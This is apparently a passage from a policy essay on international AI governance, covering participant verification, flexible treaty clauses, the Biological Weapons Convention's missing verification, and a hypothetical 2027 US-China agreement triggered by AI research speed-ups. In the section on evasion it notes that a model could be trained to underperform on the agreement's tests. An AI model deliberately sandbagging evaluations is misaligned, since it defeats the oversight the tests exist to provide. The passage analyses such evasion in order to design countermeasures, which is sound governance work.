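**Rules on who may take part.** AI can imitate thousands of citizens at little cost, so an open online vote needs a way to confirm that each participant is a real person who votes only once. Weyl and colleagues propose credentials that would prove this without revealing the person's name. Such systems need care, because failed checks in India's digital identity scheme, which covers more than 1.3 billion people, have denied some of the poorest their food rations and pensions. Choosing participants by lottery from existing population records is slower but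 much harder for bots to exploit, and may be the safer choice for important questions until the credentials have proved reliable.

Governments need secure access to AI, because officials can't safely put a secret negotiating position into a public chatbot. This requires approved computers, trained staff, records of what officials asked, and an AI system that a foreign government can't switch off.

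**Tests and experience.** A ministry can build a collection of test questions now and use it on each new model. Learning when to distrust a model's answers takes longer, because officials have to see some of them turn out wrong. They could start with a question where a mistake would do little harm. For example, governments could use an AI mediator to agree on a common form for incident reports while human negotiators draft their own version. If the governments preferred the human version, they would have lost a few weeks but learned something about the mediator before they needed it for a treaty.

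## Early agreements that can be changed later

The strongest objection to building institutions now is that a treaty is much harder to undo than a trial. Governments can discard what an AI mediator produces in a trial if they dislike it. People who write rules for transformative AI in 2027 will know less about it than people who write them later, and a poor rule may last for decades.

People who want to wait cite one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that nobody can predict a technology's effects early on. Those who want to build institutions now cite the other half, that control is harder later. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

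A simple example shows how much the ability to change a rule later can be worth. Suppose a proposed rule has a 60% chance of producing benefits worth 10 a year and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, and governments will know which after two years.

| Plan | Average value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 |
| Wait two years and adopt it only if it is good | 0.6 × 80 = 48 |
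| Adopt it now and repeal it after two years if it is bad | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 |

The gap of 28 between the first two plans is the value of waiting for information. The third plan does slightly better than waiting, but only if we assume that governments will certainly repeal a bad rule. If the chance of repeal is *q*, the plan is worth 20 + 32*q*. That beats waiting only when *q* is above 87.5%, and few treaties are that easy to undo.

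Waiting is worth 48 only if governments will still be able to agree in two years. If there is only a 50% chance of that, waiting is worth 24, and an early rule is better whenever *q* is above 12.5%. The case for acting early is therefore strongest where governments may lose the chance to agree later and can make an early agreement reasonably easy to change.

### A ban that never got its inspectors

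The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when governments leave the hard part, inspections, for later. They signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 without any. Its ban was broad enough that in 1980 the members agreed it covered weapons made by splicing genes, a technique that was brand new when they signed. But according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the secret Soviet programme was already working on such weapons.

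The members have tried to add checks ever since. In 1986 they began exchanging information each year about their biodefence programmes and most secure laboratories. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, describe the efforts that followed. A group of experts evaluated 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that combinations of them would help. Negotiators then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, but their draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The chair, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise, which the United States rejected as ineffective. Some members wanted to go ahead anyway, but NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that Tóth saw no sense in continuing without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology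 industries.

In 2022 the members created a working group to try again. By the end of its August 2026 session, they had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of its report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers of biological materials and technology among the issues still in dispute. The last five days of talks start in Geneva on 7 December. An Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process could collapse if the talks fail. Even if they succeed, the convention will still have no inspectors 54 years after governments signed it, because the passage on verification only lists what future discussions might cover.

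Since 1972, technology for detecting violations has improved a great deal, while countries have made less progress in agreeing on how to handle suspected violations. Supporters of waiting can point to the better technology, but Revill and colleagues argue that the best tools are of little use without an accepted procedure for raising a concern and investigating it.

Governments may still have been right to accept a ban without verification. The chemical weapons talks held out for a verified ban and took until 1992. Biological weapons have also spread much less than many people feared, and CBW Events gives the convention some of the credit, though armies may have found such weapons hard to use. The clearest mistake was leaving out any easy way to strengthen the convention. A formal amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the protocol talks needed consensus.

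### Legal ways to make change easier

AI rules will need changing far more often than rules for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities advance every 6 to 24 months. European countries took an average of 4.2 years to join the environmental treaties that Korula studied. If amending an AI treaty took as long, AI capabilities would go through two to eight of these cycles in the meantime.

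Lawyers have several ways around this, most of which go in a treaty's final clauses, the procedural articles at the end. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) advises drafting these clauses with precision, since they can significantly affect the treaty's substance.

A *framework convention* sets general aims and creates regular meetings and usually a secretariat, and later protocols add specific limits. Governments can sign the framework before they agree to any limits. The UN climate convention of 1992 worked this way, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then limited richer countries' emissions. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a government can attend the meetings for decades without accepting a limit. Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, and the United States never ratified it.

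The Montreal Protocol's *adjustment procedure* lets the parties tighten limits on any chemical the protocol already covers without new ratifications. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after the official notice, including those that voted against it. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out by 1996 in developed countries.

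A similar procedure would suit computing thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review these every year, or even every couple of months, which would be impractical if each revision needed ratification. But adjustment works only on what the drafters anticipated. Adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol took an amendment, which states had to ratify. If an AI treaty limited training runs by computing power, states could lower the threshold quickly, but they would need an amendment to cover a dangerous new method that used very little of it.

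Shipping law goes further by treating silence as consent. Under a 1960 safety convention, two-thirds of the members had to explicitly accept each amendment, and several never took effect because governments did not get around to accepting them. The 1974 version introduced *tacit acceptance*. Changes to most of the technical rules now take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and brought into effect in July 2004. But a government that ignored the notice of a change may fail to comply because it has no law or trained officials to apply the new rule.

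*Expiry and review clauses* force governments to reconsider an agreement. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped win over countries other than the United States. It also suggests that a law could expire after AI developers had used a certain amount of computing power, instead of on a calendar date, so that the review would come sooner in an intelligence explosion.

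However, short-term agreements may not last. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) examines 43 arms-control negotiations and agreements and finds that modest, short-term deals are easier to reach but less durable. Rivals may choose short-term deals because they distrust each other, so the short term may not be what makes these deals fail. Nelson's main example of a durable agreement, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, also weakened after the study. Russia had stopped participating in 2007, and it withdrew completely in 2023.

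With *provisional application*, a state follows a treaty before the treaty legally binds it. Syria did this in September 2013, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention took effect for Syria. But a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join. Russia did so in 2009 with an energy treaty it had been applying for about fifteen years. Some constitutions also restrict what a government may apply provisionally without its parliament's approval.

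### Trigger clauses

A *trigger clause* takes effect only when a stated event occurs or a stated threshold is reached. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to build no battleship heavier than 35,000 tons, but they could go higher if a country outside the treaty did. In early 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it was staying within the limit. Japan refused to say, and that June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to suspect Japan, which was secretly building ships of more than 60,000 tons.

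Trigger clauses suit rivals who disagree about the future. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if one begins. The main weakness is that somebody has to establish that the triggering event has happened, often when one party badly wants to deny it.

Arms agreements also use triggers in a narrower sense, to mean whatever sets off an inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. An agreement gained points if inspections happened automatically, so that the host could not delay or reject them. The score also covered the number of checks, the depth of access, the stages of a weapon's life that inspectors could see, the inspectors' independence, and the use of satellites and similar methods.

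| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| Treaty on medium-range missiles (INF) | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but with large exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, scored above the high-risk average because of its automatic triggers and deep access. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explains such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. For AI, they expect reporting duties and triggers to be easier to agree on than deep access to models and training data.

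They also conclude that access and triggers determine whether verification can work when cheating is most likely. The scores measure what the parties agreed to, not what happened afterwards, so they cannot show this. New START had the second-highest score, yet Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022. Automatic triggers probably help more against a host that stalls than against one that has decided to stop cooperating.

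### A short agreement for 2027

The United States and China could sign a short agreement in 2027 that combines several of these devices and is open to other countries. All the numbers below are invented.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Secretariat | Thirty staff in a neutral country keep records, choose test problems and call meetings |
| Register | Each government records new AI chips and deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of its list every three months |
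| Measurement | Each government tests every three months how much AI speeds up AI research at its leading companies |
| First trigger: research at twice the normal speed | Monthly tests; senior officials meet within 14 days; the two sides open their registers to each other |
| Second trigger: five times the normal speed | For 90 days, no company increases the computing power it uses for AI research, and inspectors visit the main sites |
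| Expiry | Five years after signing, unless both governments renew |

The triggers depend on research speed because it gives some warning of an intelligence explosion. An AI incident could also be a trigger. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can set thresholds for which incidents need an international response. But an incident usually means some harm has already occurred.

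The share of research that AI does would be a poor measure. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by

**1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)**

A company where AI does half the work instantly speeds up only twofold, while one where AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast speeds up 5.3-fold. Measuring the speed directly is better.

Neither government would give the other's testers access to its best models, so a national safety institute or similar body would test the companies in its own country. The secretariat would draw research problems at random from a sealed collection. Some of a company's researchers would work on them with its best internal AI, and others would use a fixed older model as the baseline. The institute would compare their times and send the scores and records, but not the model, to the other side. Outside researchers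 already run smaller comparisons, such as TasteVal, but none measures the speed of a whole company.

**How high to set the triggers.** A trigger has to be well below the level that worries people, because the speed-up will keep growing while officials test, meet and act:

**trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose both governments want to act before research reaches eight times its normal speed, and testing and responding take six months. They can set the trigger at 5.7 times normal speed if the speed-up doubles every year, but they need to set it at 2 times if it doubles every three months. The leading models' efficiency on TasteVal has been doubling about every three months, although whole research programmes probably speed up more slowly. The gap between the two triggers in the table allows for both possibilities.

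**What happens when a trigger is met.** The duties under the first trigger are light, and both governments could apply them provisionally from the day they sign. The second trigger is much harder to act on, because each government needs the legal power to stop its own companies from using more computing power. In the United States that would probably take an act of Congress. If Congress had not passed one before the trigger was met, nobody would have clear authority to order the freeze. Ninety days is also far too short to negotiate a treaty from nothing, so the secretariat would need drafts of a longer agreement ready.

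**How a party could evade it.** A company could submit a weaker model for testing, train its model to do badly on the tests, or move the research to a subsidiary abroad. A national institute might overlook this if its government wanted to stay ahead. To make evasion harder, the agreement could cover a company's research anywhere in the world and protect employees who report cheating to the secretariat. The two governments could also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises in past treaties, all between two parties. As with the Japanese battleships, a missing report should be treated as if the trigger had been met. Even with these measures, a secret government laboratory would be hard to detect.

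A government with an unwelcome score could say that the problems were too easy or the comparison unfair, and it might be right. Scholefield and colleagues warn that small changes to a test's prompts can considerably change a model's results. TasteVal also used only eight problems, which left a wide margin of error around the best model's 2.3-fold advantage. Even with four times as many problems, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.6 to 3.2, which would not show whether the true figure was above 2. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance to go by the best estimate.

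They would also need a rule for what happens during a dispute. The duties could apply for 30 days while both institutes repeat the test on new problems, and then lapse unless the second result confirms the first. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar default. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no veto could protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a well-designed default can settle what the rules require without ensuring that states comply.

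The leading country could also withdraw just before its companies reached the second trigger. The agreement could treat notice of withdrawal as meeting the first trigger, and require any freeze already under way to last its full 90 days. This would warn the other side, but it might not do much more.

### Who gets to change the rules

Terms that are easy to change may help whichever country is strongest when they are renegotiated. A country that expects to fall behind in AI signs an agreement partly for protection. If the agreement comes up for renewal after a rival has pulled far ahead, the rival can demand better terms or let the agreement lapse.

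Voting rules do not remove this danger. In October 2025 governments were due to adopt a charge on ships' emissions, which would have taken effect by tacit acceptance. The United States opposed it and threatened supporters with visa restrictions and port fees, and a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. Requiring consensus protects weaker countries from changes they dislike, but it also lets any member block updates to a rule. Western governments accuse Russia of doing this in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology.

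Renewal can also help the weaker side. When Intelsat began, the American member had 61% of the votes. The later permanent agreements capped any member's share at 40%, because other countries had become more important to the network and the United States wanted to keep them in it. The leader in AI may not need its partners in that way, and could need them less each year if AI replaces the workers, suppliers and customers they provide.

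Some terms should therefore be easier to change than others. Incident forms, test problems and units of measurement can change by tacit acceptance, since a bad change does limited harm and governments can reverse it. Votes, shares of benefits and guarantees of sovereignty should change only with every party's consent. Thresholds are harder to classify because a change that looks technical, such as raising the second trigger from five to fifty, would abolish the freeze in practice. One answer is to allow a quick procedure for tightening a limit but require every party's consent to loosen it. A limit that proved too strict could then last until the agreement expired, which is a good reason to keep the expiry date.

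The agreement's default also matters if governments cannot agree on renewal. In the example, the agreement ends after five years, so a country that has pulled ahead can escape it by doing nothing. If the old terms continued for another two years by default, that country would have to persuade the others or openly withdraw. A longer default might make it less willing to sign in 2027, but governments could settle the default more easily now than in 2032, when they may know which of them wants to leave.
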